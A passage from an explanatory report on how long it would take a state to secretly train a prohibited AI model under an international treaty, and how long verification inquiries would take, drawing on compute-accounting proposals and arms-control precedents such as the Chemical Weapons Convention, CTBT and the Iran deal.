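The sizes of many commercial runs are uncertain. For *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI takes the figure from the developer's publications where it can, and otherwise works it out from details such as the hardware and the duration, using the run-time formula in reverse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, Epoch AI had little more than a remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From this it estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. On 10,000 chips at the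 table's speed, a run in that range would take 13 to 117 days. Inspectors at a flagged cluster would at least have meter readings, which Epoch AI lacked.

Runs of this scale are also becoming common. xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the trend continues, there will be around 30 notable models of that size by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

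### What shortens the time

Better training methods reduce the amount of work. With the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study, the work needed for a given capability is

FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today ÷ 3^t

Training time on a fixed cluster falls at the same rate. Sixteen H100s need two years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. They could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year of such progress, in 81 days after two years, and in 27 days after three. A capability that requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in less than six years.

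To keep the same protection, the treaty's members would have to lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to five after one year and to one after two. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress at the average pace.

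Fast progress gives developers a reason to keep runs short. Suppose a run would take T years if it started today, and that the developer waits s years for better methods before starting. The run then ends after

s + T ÷ 3^s years.

For small s, waiting makes the run finish earlier if T exceeds 1 ÷ ln 3 years (0.91 years, or about eleven months). Improvements in chips would shorten this limit. Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models with known or estimated training durations and expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. It projected that frontier runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2025 to 2029.

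A treaty that successfully restricted research would weaken this reason to keep runs short. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, waiting for better methods would lead to an earlier finish only for runs longer than about two and a half years. It would then make sense for a government with a small hidden cluster to start a two-year run immediately, because a later run with better methods would be unlikely to overtake it. Research restrictions prevent short runs from producing strong models, but they also make long secret runs more worthwhile.

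A checkpoint shortens a run as an enriched stockpile shortens enrichment, because only the rest of the work counts:

remaining time = (target FLOP − FLOP already done) ÷ FLOP per second

If a state already had a checkpoint trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, 1,000 chips could bring the total to 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, instead of the 12 days needed from scratch. The state could have done the earlier training at another site or before the treaty existed.

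A state that secretly trains an existing model further would skip almost all of the work that produced it, though the old model's design may limit how much the state can gain. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, by Scher and colleagues' count, and many of their developers had published the weights. No treaty could recall those copies. MIRI's draft therefore classes any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 chips reach in 28 hours.

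Post-training can add a lot of capability with a small share of the total FLOP, and some gains require no training at all. Scher and colleagues point to OpenAI's o-series, models that improve their answers by spending more computation on each one. They also mention that somebody might discover a prompting method that makes an old model perform much better on an important test. The weights would not change, so a monitor looking for training would find nothing, and the remaining run time would be zero.

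### What lengthens it

A state that wants to avoid raising an alarm may have to use fewer chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether they could find clusters of 1,000.

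How much this slows a cheat depends on the ceiling. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips passes 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours at the table's speed, so hiding barely delays the state. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the same cluster needs 117 days, or about a year at DeepSeek's speed, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips needs more than three years even in the best case. Inspectors who force a cheat into small sites therefore gain a lot of time under a high ceiling but only hours or days under MIRI's low ceiling, although the model the state obtains in that case is also much weaker.

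A state could hide some chips, because the whereabouts of many are unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. It had located the facilities housing only 15 per cent of all the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Most of the chips it had not located are probably in ordinary commercial use, and governments have means of tracing them that a research institute lacks.

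A state could also spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips carry out one large run together. Utilisation would probably fall because links between buildings are slower than links inside one. If it fell by half, four such sites would match 10,000 chips in one place. The run would take longer, but no single building would be large enough for satellites to identify reliably.

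Developers also need time before a large run begins. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who considers experiments essential before a company commits to a long pre-training run. A state trying an untested method in secret would also have to choose between spending weeks on smaller trials and risking a wasted main run. But the trials may not lengthen the violation much. Under MIRI's draft, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so a state could do many of them openly and start the prohibited run only once it was confident.

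Hardware failures also delay a run, especially in large clusters. If each chip, with its share of the cables and power supply, fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every 4.4 hours. If each failure stops the whole run, the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, and a restart takes 15 minutes, each failure delays the run by about 45 minutes on average, and the run takes roughly a sixth longer. More frequent checkpoints would reduce this delay. A flaw that spoils the model itself causes a much longer delay, because the operator may have to return to a checkpoint from days earlier or start again.

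The state also needs chips to use the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, just enough for one copy and some working data. The 1,000 hidden chips that trained such a model could run about 60 copies, and a data centre with 100,000 chips could run about 6,000. One copy can answer many requests at once, but a government hoping to replace thousands of researchers or run large cyber operations might need more computing power than its hidden site could provide.

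A state that finished a secret training run could then load the model into a data centre that had been serving customers with a permitted one. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether a cluster is creating a new AI than whether an existing AI is doing something dangerous. The need for chips therefore delays the benefits of a secret run most for a state without large lawful data centres.

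### Leaving the treaty and building capacity

Breakout in the wider sense can begin with a withdrawal. The state announces that it is leaving, or simply stops complying, and then builds the capacity that the treaty denied it. The time it needs is roughly

time to obtain chips + time to build the data centre + time for experiments + run time,

less whatever it can do in parallel. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements should end and uses construction times to set a notice period for withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and begins to build. The members need enough warning to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for one drawing a gigawatt, as much power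 as a large nuclear reactor supplies, allows twelve. Finke takes these figures from Epoch AI and recommends four months' notice.

With 100,000 H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take two months at the table's speed, or six at DeepSeek's. The state would have its model roughly six to ten months after it started if construction takes four months, or 14 to 18 months if construction takes 12. These estimates assume that the state already has the chips and a power supply for them.

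Finke says his recommendation assumes that members have no reliable way to foresee or prevent a build-up elsewhere, although large-scale monitoring of chips might give them one. It also assumes that the limit is about as high as what one American data centre contributes to a frontier run, and that construction does not get faster. If the limit were as low as MIRI's, a much smaller building would be enough, and the four-month figure would probably be too long.

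Construction time matters less for the United States and China, which have the most to gain from leaving, because both would keep large data centres under either kind of treaty to run permitted models. A government that expelled the inspectors could use these for training at once, unless the treaty had made them unsuitable. MIRI's draft allows the technical body to restrict the connections between chips, since current training methods need much faster links than inference does. The government would then have to replace cables and switches before training, which should take far less time than building a new data centre.

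MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, three times Finke's figure. During that year the departing state would have to surrender its monitored clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or permanently disable them. A state that complied would have to rebuild an industry before it could train anything large. Scher and colleagues recognise that a state leaving in order to train a prohibited model has strong reason to refuse, and note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest stronger barriers for governments that want them, such as shutdown switches that let the United States and China each disable the other's clusters.

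A treaty can control in advance how many chips a state holds on the day it leaves. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips. The limit would allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while stopping any state from accumulating a surplus for a later breakout. The Iran deal's caps on centrifuges and enriched uranium had the same purpose.

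Without a cap, time to breakout would shrink even if everybody complied. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's stock grew at that pace and training methods improved threefold a year, it could reach a given capability 7.5 times faster after one year, cutting a 58-day run to about eight days. The cap would slow the growth of the stock, and the research restrictions are supposed to slow the improvement in methods. MIRI's draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips, and any transfer of the machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. Chips usually last only a few years, but a state that joined, built its own factories and then left could keep producing them.

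### Copies and the unknown danger point

A finished model is a file that a state can copy as often as it likes, whereas each additional bomb requires enriching more uranium. Copying 1,000 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes. If inspectors reach a cluster an hour after the run has ended, they may find the chips and even the model, but they cannot establish that no other copy exists, and switching off the cluster at that point does not undo the violation.

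Nuclear planners also know roughly how much material a weapon takes. The IAEA and its critics disagree by a factor of about eight over the significant quantity, but the amount for a given design does not change from year to year. No comparable figure exists for the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and ask readers to treat the paper's thresholds as guesses. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

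Size is a poor guide to capability even among current models. Transformer noted that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI's methods were less advanced than its competitors'. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP with excellent methods might therefore be more dangerous than a run of 10^26 FLOP with mediocre ones, but investigators who counted operations would rank the larger run as more dangerous.

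MIRI's draft treaty uses a legal rule in place of a known point at which training becomes dangerous. It presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence. The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The rule lets investigators estimate breakout time as the time a run needs to reach the limit. However, a run can pass the limit without producing anything dangerous, and a state with better methods than the treaty's drafters expected might have a dangerous model before its run reaches the limit.

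## The steps from a hardware alarm to a verdict

No treaty body has investigated a disputed training run, so any estimate of the investigation time has to draw on proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists steps, without deadlines, that a verification body could take when evidence is inconclusive. The body would ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious site more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.

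In the opening example, busy chips had almost empty logs and the operator blamed a software update. A full inquiry into that alarm would have eight steps. The estimates in the last column are unsourced guesses for this example.

| Step | Published duration | Estimate for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cross-check | none found | under a day |
| Questions to the operator | Baker and colleagues suppose "days" | 1–5 days |
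| Release of logs | none found | 1–7 days |
| Re-execution of samples | none found | 1–3 days, if everything is ready |
| Site visit | 12 hours to reach the site (Scher and colleagues) | 2–7 days |
| Laboratory examination of chips | 14 days' notice to move a chip (Scher and colleagues) | 2–8 weeks |
| Technical report | none found | 3–14 days |
| Council decision | Baker and colleagues suppose "days" | 1–14 days |

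The steps take 9 to 51 days without the laboratory step, and 23 to 107 days with it, if they are done one after another. Some steps could overlap, and an inquiry that clears the operator early would skip the rest.

### Cross-check, questions and logs

The cross-check uses records that the monitors already have. Software compares the power readings, the network traffic and the register of chips with the operator's declarations, and estimates how much of the cluster's activity the declarations explain. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. One of their formulas is

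chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

A thousand chips running for twelve days use 288,000 chip-hours. Suppose the operator claims to have done 10^23 operations of inference for customers. If the chips reached 10 per cent of their peak, this work took about 278,000 chip-hours, which is nearly all of the total. If they reached 50 per cent, it took about 56,000, leaving some 230,000 unexplained. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. A cautious verification body would assume a high figure, so that nobody could hide a training run by pretending to be inefficient, but an honest operator with slow software might then fail the check. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient.

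Power readings alone can't settle the matter. Chips also use power to move data, so the same reading might mean 4 × 10^23 operations of training or 10^23 of inference. The pattern of the readings over time is more informative. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a detector that first decides whether a workload is AI, and then whether it is training or inference. The detector can recognize training mainly because the chips regularly update the model's weights, which they never do during inference. The paper also includes recordings of four ways of disguising training, one of which follows a short update with a return to inference. It adds a rule to catch the brief dip that an update leaves in the signal, with a threshold set so that the rule never mistook genuine inference for training in its recordings. A state could still invent a disguise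 that the paper did not test.

A broken meter or an outdated register can delay the cross-check. Under MIRI's draft treaty, states have to update their registers of chips only every 90 days.

The verification body then asks the operator for a testable explanation of the discrepancy. A company that blames an update has to name the version, the installation date and the machines affected. The answer may take days if engineers have to investigate the fault or the government wants to approve the wording. Baker and colleagues cite arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts for such exchanges, which would at least save the time needed to set one up.

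Next, the operator releases its logs, including customers' requests, the model's answers, software versions, job schedules and bills. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single network tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so recording all the traffic between chips would be impractical. Customers' requests and the model's answers take up far less space, and storing them would add roughly 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing them.

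Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data kept, and a government may use the same cluster for classified work. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might limit the risk of leaks by keeping data for only a few days if no discrepancy appears. With a seven-day limit, the operator in the example would have deleted the first five days of records before the alarm on day 12. The retention period therefore has to be longer than the expected detection delay.

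### Why re-execution could save the most time

The verification body can rerun a random sample of the claimed computations and see whether the results match. If the preparations are in place, this takes hours and requires no travel. The check can also clear an innocent operator, because a complete set of records that passes it accounts for what the chips were doing in the past. A site visit that finds nothing suspicious doesn't show what they were doing a week earlier.

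*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the figures needed to estimate the size of such a check. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), so the operator's 10^23 operations would amount to 5 × 10^11 tokens. An average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, involves about 6,000 tokens. The operator is therefore claiming to have served about 83 million requests in twelve days.

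The verification body does not need to check them all. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the chips spent half their time on a secret run and the operator invented half of the requests to cover it, ten checks would have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing the fraud. A run of 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's approval threshold, would occupy the cluster for only 2.5 per cent of the twelve days. If 2.5 per cent of the records were false, 120 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. In Cankaya's example, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of detecting a false share of 0.1 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the total number of records, so 3,200 would also be enough for a billion requests.

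Rerunning 3,200 average requests takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Sixteen H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak would finish in ten minutes.

Training takes much more work to check. If the operator had claimed to be doing a permitted training run, inspectors would choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them. If the operator saved a checkpoint every hour, repeating one stretch would take 1,000 chips an hour, or sixteen chips about 62 hours. Checking smaller pieces would reduce the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that divides training into blocks and saves a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the data at the edges of each. A verifier can then recompute selected blocks and share the work among several machines.

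### What re-execution needs in advance

Besides the requests themselves, the saved inputs Cankaya lists are the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together at each step). Most of these rarely change. The batch size changes more often, but recording it adds only one number per step.

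The operator also has to commit to its complete list of records before inspectors choose their sample, or it could compute only the ones they ask for. Even a perfect match doesn't show when a computation took place, because a state with hidden chips elsewhere could run plausible requests after the alarm and present them as earlier work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and four co-authors, 2026) proposes a gateway device to address this. Taps on the network cables would capture the traffic into and out of the cluster, and the device would process it for later verification. Records invented after the alarm would not match the captured traffic. The proposal supplies the evidence for re-execution but does not cover the checking itself.

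**Deterministic software.** Computers round the results of addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size. A rerun may therefore give a slightly different result even if nobody cheated. Inspectors could tolerate small differences, but Cankaya warns that a cheat could use the tolerance to hide extra computation or secret messages.

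Cankaya's experiments suggest that exact matching is feasible for inference. Two widely used programs for running models gave bit-for-bit identical results under the same conditions without special settings, except with some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the calculations of several types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. It matched every intermediate value checked in the main components of a small model, Qwen3-4B. A verification body might therefore not need the same chips as the accused state.

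Rounding errors could even help check the operator's account in the example. Cankaya found differences of 1 to 5 per cent in a model's internal values between two major versions of Nvidia's software. If the operator's update changed those parts of the software, the saved answers should change on the date the operator gave. But if the logs list the wrong version, an honest operator's records will fail the test.

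The evidence on training is weaker, because Cankaya tested only inference. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed, and sets a limit, determined by experiment, on how far honest results may drift. AFTUNE also allows for small differences. Cankaya points out, citing a technical report from DeepSeek, that deterministic methods exist for training too and that frontier developers already prefer them. Treaty members could require these methods for large declared runs if the slowdown is as small as DeepSeek claims.

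*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that accepts inference results by default and recomputes them if somebody disputes them. To make this work, the system fixes the type of chip for each request and the versions of the software and drivers. An operator that wanted to clear its name quickly would have to run its cluster under the same constraints from the start.

**Rerunning the requests requires a site both sides trust.** The rerun uses the operator's model and its customers' data. The accused state will not want to send these to a rival's computers, and the inspectors won't trust a machine that the accused state controls. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building small trusted clusters among the open engineering challenges. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI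 Governance*. They think rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort, and one of their schemes includes a data centre that both sides have verified. A treaty's members would have to build it before the first dispute, because building it would take far longer than the rest of the inquiry.

Secure areas inside ordinary chips might do part of the job, but *OVIG* cites research showing that AI workloads there remain open to some attacks. Cryptographic proofs could let an operator show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes. It also describes a way to settle a disagreement between two servers about the result of the same inference, provided at least one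 is honest. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the model's size. If each step halved the part in dispute, a model with a trillion weights would need about 40 steps. This method can't resolve a treaty dispute, where the two sides disagree about whether the chips ran something else altogether.

Researchers also have not ruled out forged records. Baker and colleagues describe how an operator could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one, claim the same work more than once, or write "training" code that merely loads finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors could look for duplicates, require the operator to shuffle its training data in a verifiably random order, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data used just before it was saved. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and it remains unclear which combination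 would be sufficient.

### The site visit and the laboratory

Inspectors at the site compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, examine seals and cables, copy local logs and interview staff. They then list any physical discrepancies or report that they found none. Scher and colleagues give an example access rule that would let a team reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If inspectors are already stationed at the site, the visit can start at once. Visas, security clearances and disputes about which rooms are open to inspection could cause delays. The Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection, which is one that a member requests because it suspects a violation.

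Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Without re-execution, inspectors would depend more on interviews and local records, and their work would take longer. The engineers who installed the update would be obvious people to interview. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might tell only a few loyal employees about a secret project, so consistent answers from the rest would prove little.

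A laboratory would examine a few chips and monitoring devices for tampering. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could forge its attestation. Technicians can remove a chip's layers one by one, scan them and compare the result with the manufacturer's design. The process destroys the chip, and Baker and colleagues consider the comparison an unsolved research problem.

Getting the chip to the laboratory also takes time. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, except in emergencies. Unless inspectors could use that exception, the notice period alone would take two weeks. The accused state might also object that the chip or its firmware contains secrets. In the example, investigators would have little reason to start with the laboratory, because nothing in the alarm suggests that anyone tampered with the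 chips.

### Telling a fault from a concealed run

Chips can be busy while the logs are empty because the logging program broke, or because the operator switched it off to hide a training run. A state planning a violation would probably choose a common fault as its cover story. In the first days, investigators know mostly how much power and bandwidth the cluster used, and both explanations can fit those figures.

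Suppose monitors raise 100 alarms, one caused by a secret run and 99 by faults. The secret run leaves busy chips and empty logs, and so do 33 of the faults. When investigators see this pattern, the probability of a secret run is 1 in 34, or about 3 per cent. They then re-execute samples from all 34 clusters. The cluster with the secret run fails the test, but so do three others whose operators recorded the wrong software version. The probability that a failing cluster hosted a secret run is therefore 1 in 4. That is a strong reason to continue the inquiry, but three of the four operators are innocent.

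Better evidence takes longer to collect. If an update broke the logging, it should also break logging on other machines with the same configuration, which engineers can check by installing it on a test system. Eighty-three million requests would also leave traces outside the cluster, such as bills and customers' own records. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep logs themselves and submit them on request. Inspectors could contact randomly chosen customers, although a government might ask state-owned companies to lie.

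Investigators can also learn from the days after the alarm. If the operator repairs the logging and the new logs show heavy customer traffic at the same power level as before, its explanation becomes more believable. If the power pattern changes once the inquiry begins, investigators have a reason to ask why. A training run also produces checkpoints, but the operator can delete or move them before anyone searches the storage.

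A well-prepared state could make the investigation harder by serving real customers on most of the cluster while training on the rest. The bills and many of the records would then be genuine. Random sampling would still expose the false records, provided that the records account for all of the chips' time.

### The technical report and the council

The technical report turns the evidence into a finding. The people writing it would have to agree on how likely a violation is and how much they can disclose. To protect commercial secrets, Baker and colleagues would ideally have compliance tests return only a yes or a no, and they propose releasing more detail if a case remains unclear. Even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. A council might therefore learn that a test failed but get little explanation of why. Experts from rival governments could also spend weeks disagreeing about the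 report's wording.

The proposals describe the monitoring in much more detail than who decides what the evidence means. Baker and colleagues refer to a "Verifier" and to "enforcing parties" without saying who they would be. Their steps for unclear cases take up less than two pages of the appendix and do not specify how certain the Verifier must be before it declares a violation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also does not address whether a declared workload complies with the rules. An accused state could keep asking for more tests as long as nobody has settled how much evidence is enough.

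Most of these researchers limited their scope on purpose. Scher and Thiergart cover verification and leave out enforcement. Baker and colleagues study how to check technical rules and treat the choice of effective rules as separate work. They also worry that the monitoring system could be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Harack and colleagues treat the choice of institution as a political question and discuss whether an international body is desirable at all. Engineers can reasonably develop the tools first, since the same tools could serve different institutions. But the choice of institution determines how long the last two steps take, so a complete estimate of the investigation time has to account for it.

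In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese members of the Executive Council take active decisions by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. If the accused state were a smaller country, the two could agree on a verdict within days. If it were the United States or China, it could block a verdict in the Council and probably also a challenge inspection. The draft also commits members to a dispute resolution process meant to avoid unnecessary action against a state.

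Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement is viable without both countries, and that both would insist on a large say anyway. They expect a small Council to be more flexible, and the technical body to act quickly as long as neither member objects. The two countries would also check each other independently, so neither would need the other's consent to reach its own conclusion.

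That answers the objection for the two governments with the strongest intelligence services. Other members would have to choose between an American account and a Chinese one. Two separate inquiries might also reach opposite conclusions from the same meter readings. A re-execution result that both governments could reproduce would narrow the disagreement, but the accused state could still reject the conclusion. Leaving the determination to the ISIA, as the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It does, would avoid a deadlock at that point, but the governments would still have to decide whether to act on the finding.

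## How long past compliance investigations took

The estimate of 9 to 107 days for the example alarm assumes that the accused state answers questions and lets inspectors in. Three arms control agreements set deadlines for similar steps. The IAEA's inquiries in North Korea, Iran and Syria provide dates for cases where the state resisted.

### Deadlines in three agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the treaty article reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the Executive Council 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or beyond the treaty's scope. Stopping one takes the votes of three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 governments, and neither the accuser nor the accused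 may vote.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable for challenge inspections. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the site and 72 hours to negotiate the site's boundary, so it must grant access within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection may last 84 hours. With 12 hours' notice and every later step at its maximum, the inspectors leave 8.5 days after the notice. Their final report is due 30 days later, but the Council has no deadline for deciding whether a violation took place.

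The host must also start recording vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive. The inspectors later take over the exits and may search departing vehicles other than private cars, but they may not search people. These rules suit a chemical plant, where a cheat would have to remove equipment by truck. At a data centre, inspectors would also have to watch the network.

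Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members vote for it (CTBTO, 2023). The Council must vote within 96 hours of the request. The accused state has up to 72 of those hours to explain itself, which may leave the Council less than a day to consider the explanation. Inspectors arrive within six days of the request and send a progress report within 25 days of the vote. After that, the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. It can last 60 days from approval, and the Council may add 70 more, so the longest inspection would end 134 days after the request.

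Inspections for underground nuclear tests need to be long because radioactive gases from an explosion can take weeks to seep to the surface. They also need to start early because some of these gases decay quickly (xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days). Inspectors at a data centre would need to start early too, because operators delete logs on a schedule, but they would have no reason to wait for months.

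The 2015 Iran deal had separate time limits for access and for disputes about compliance. If the IAEA asked to see an undeclared site, it had 14 days to agree on access with Iran. If they failed, a Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union had seven days to settle the dispute, by consensus or with five of its eight votes, and Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The annex published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, required the Commission to meet on such a dispute within three days. Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, China and Russia could not have blocked access without a Western vote. The 24 days began only with the formal request for access. Before that, the IAEA had to ask Iran for an explanation, and that exchange had no fixed time limit.

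For other disputes, the text published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2015) gave the Joint Commission 15 days, foreign ministers or an advisory board another 15, and the Commission five more to consider the board's opinion. After those 35 days, a state that was still dissatisfied could notify the UN Security Council, which then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping sanctions lifted. If it did not, the earlier UN sanctions returned, a process diplomats call snapback. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, whereas a veto can normally be used to protect an ally from sanctions. The two stages take 65 days, or 89 if the dispute begins with a refused inspection.

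### Which of these procedures governments have used

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has accused several members of violations. A government might hold back because a request would reveal its intelligence, or because a search that found nothing would help a guilty state. It might also expect to be inspected in return.

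Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power is the suspected violator's patron. Their data cover 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, but they give no figures for this pattern. They propose that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. A hardware alarm that sent inspectors to the site, for example, would remove the wait for an accuser. It would also lead to more visits to honest operators with faulty meters, and it would not speed up anything after the visit.

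The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder clarification procedure, which requires an answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 member states used it to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the limit, largely with questions of its own, and the dispute continued.

The fact-finding missions in Syria, which the convention's inspectorate organised under separate arrangements, came closest to a real challenge inspection. Inspectors reached Damascus within a week of the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018. Security problems, including gunfire at a UN team, kept them from the first site until 21 April. They published their final report on 1 March 2019, almost eleven months after the attack. A separate team with a mandate to identify those responsible blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023.

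The CTBT's inspection deadlines are untested because the treaty is not yet in force, and inspections can begin only once it is, according to *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 listed states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The treaty organization's staff have so far only rehearsed inspections, in large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

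Nobody ever invoked the Iran deal's 24-day procedure. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two sites under the additional protocol, which normally requires access at 24 hours' notice, and Iran refused for seven months. The deal had given Western governments a five-vote majority in the Joint Commission, but the United States had left by then. The three European governments and the EU had only four votes and would have needed China or Russia for a fifth.

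France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the 35-day dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that the participants extended the discussion on 23 January and then, on 4 February, extended it indefinitely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the participants could prolong the first two stages for as long as they liked by consensus. Any E3 country could therefore have blocked an extension and insisted on a decision. They preferred to keep the deal alive, and notified the Security Council five years and seven months after starting the procedure.

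The final 30 days ran on schedule. The E3 sent their notification on 28 August 2025, and the UN resolutions took effect again at 20:00 New York time on 27 September, according to the three governments' statement on the German Federal Foreign Office's website. EEAS's *Iran* (2025) describes intensive diplomacy during that month, but it did not extend the 30 days. The E3 also had a reason to act when they did, because the power to restore sanctions was due to expire in October, as *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, dates the deal's entry into force to 18 October 2015, with the Security Council's role to end ten years later. The E3 therefore started the 30-day process with 51 days left.

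The United States had tried and failed to restore the sanctions in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. According to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*, the Council's president declined to act and thirteen members denied that the American notification was valid. An automatic deadline thus works only if the members accept that the state triggering it has the right to do so.

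Iran responded to the return of UN sanctions by announcing that it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA, though according to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025), the details were unclear.

### Four IAEA inquiries

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a state has violated its safeguards agreement. The Board has no deadline for that decision. The table gives the main dates for four inquiries and the time from the first evidence to the Board's finding of non-compliance.

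| Inquiry | First evidence | Request for access | Finding | Referral to the Security Council | Evidence to finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
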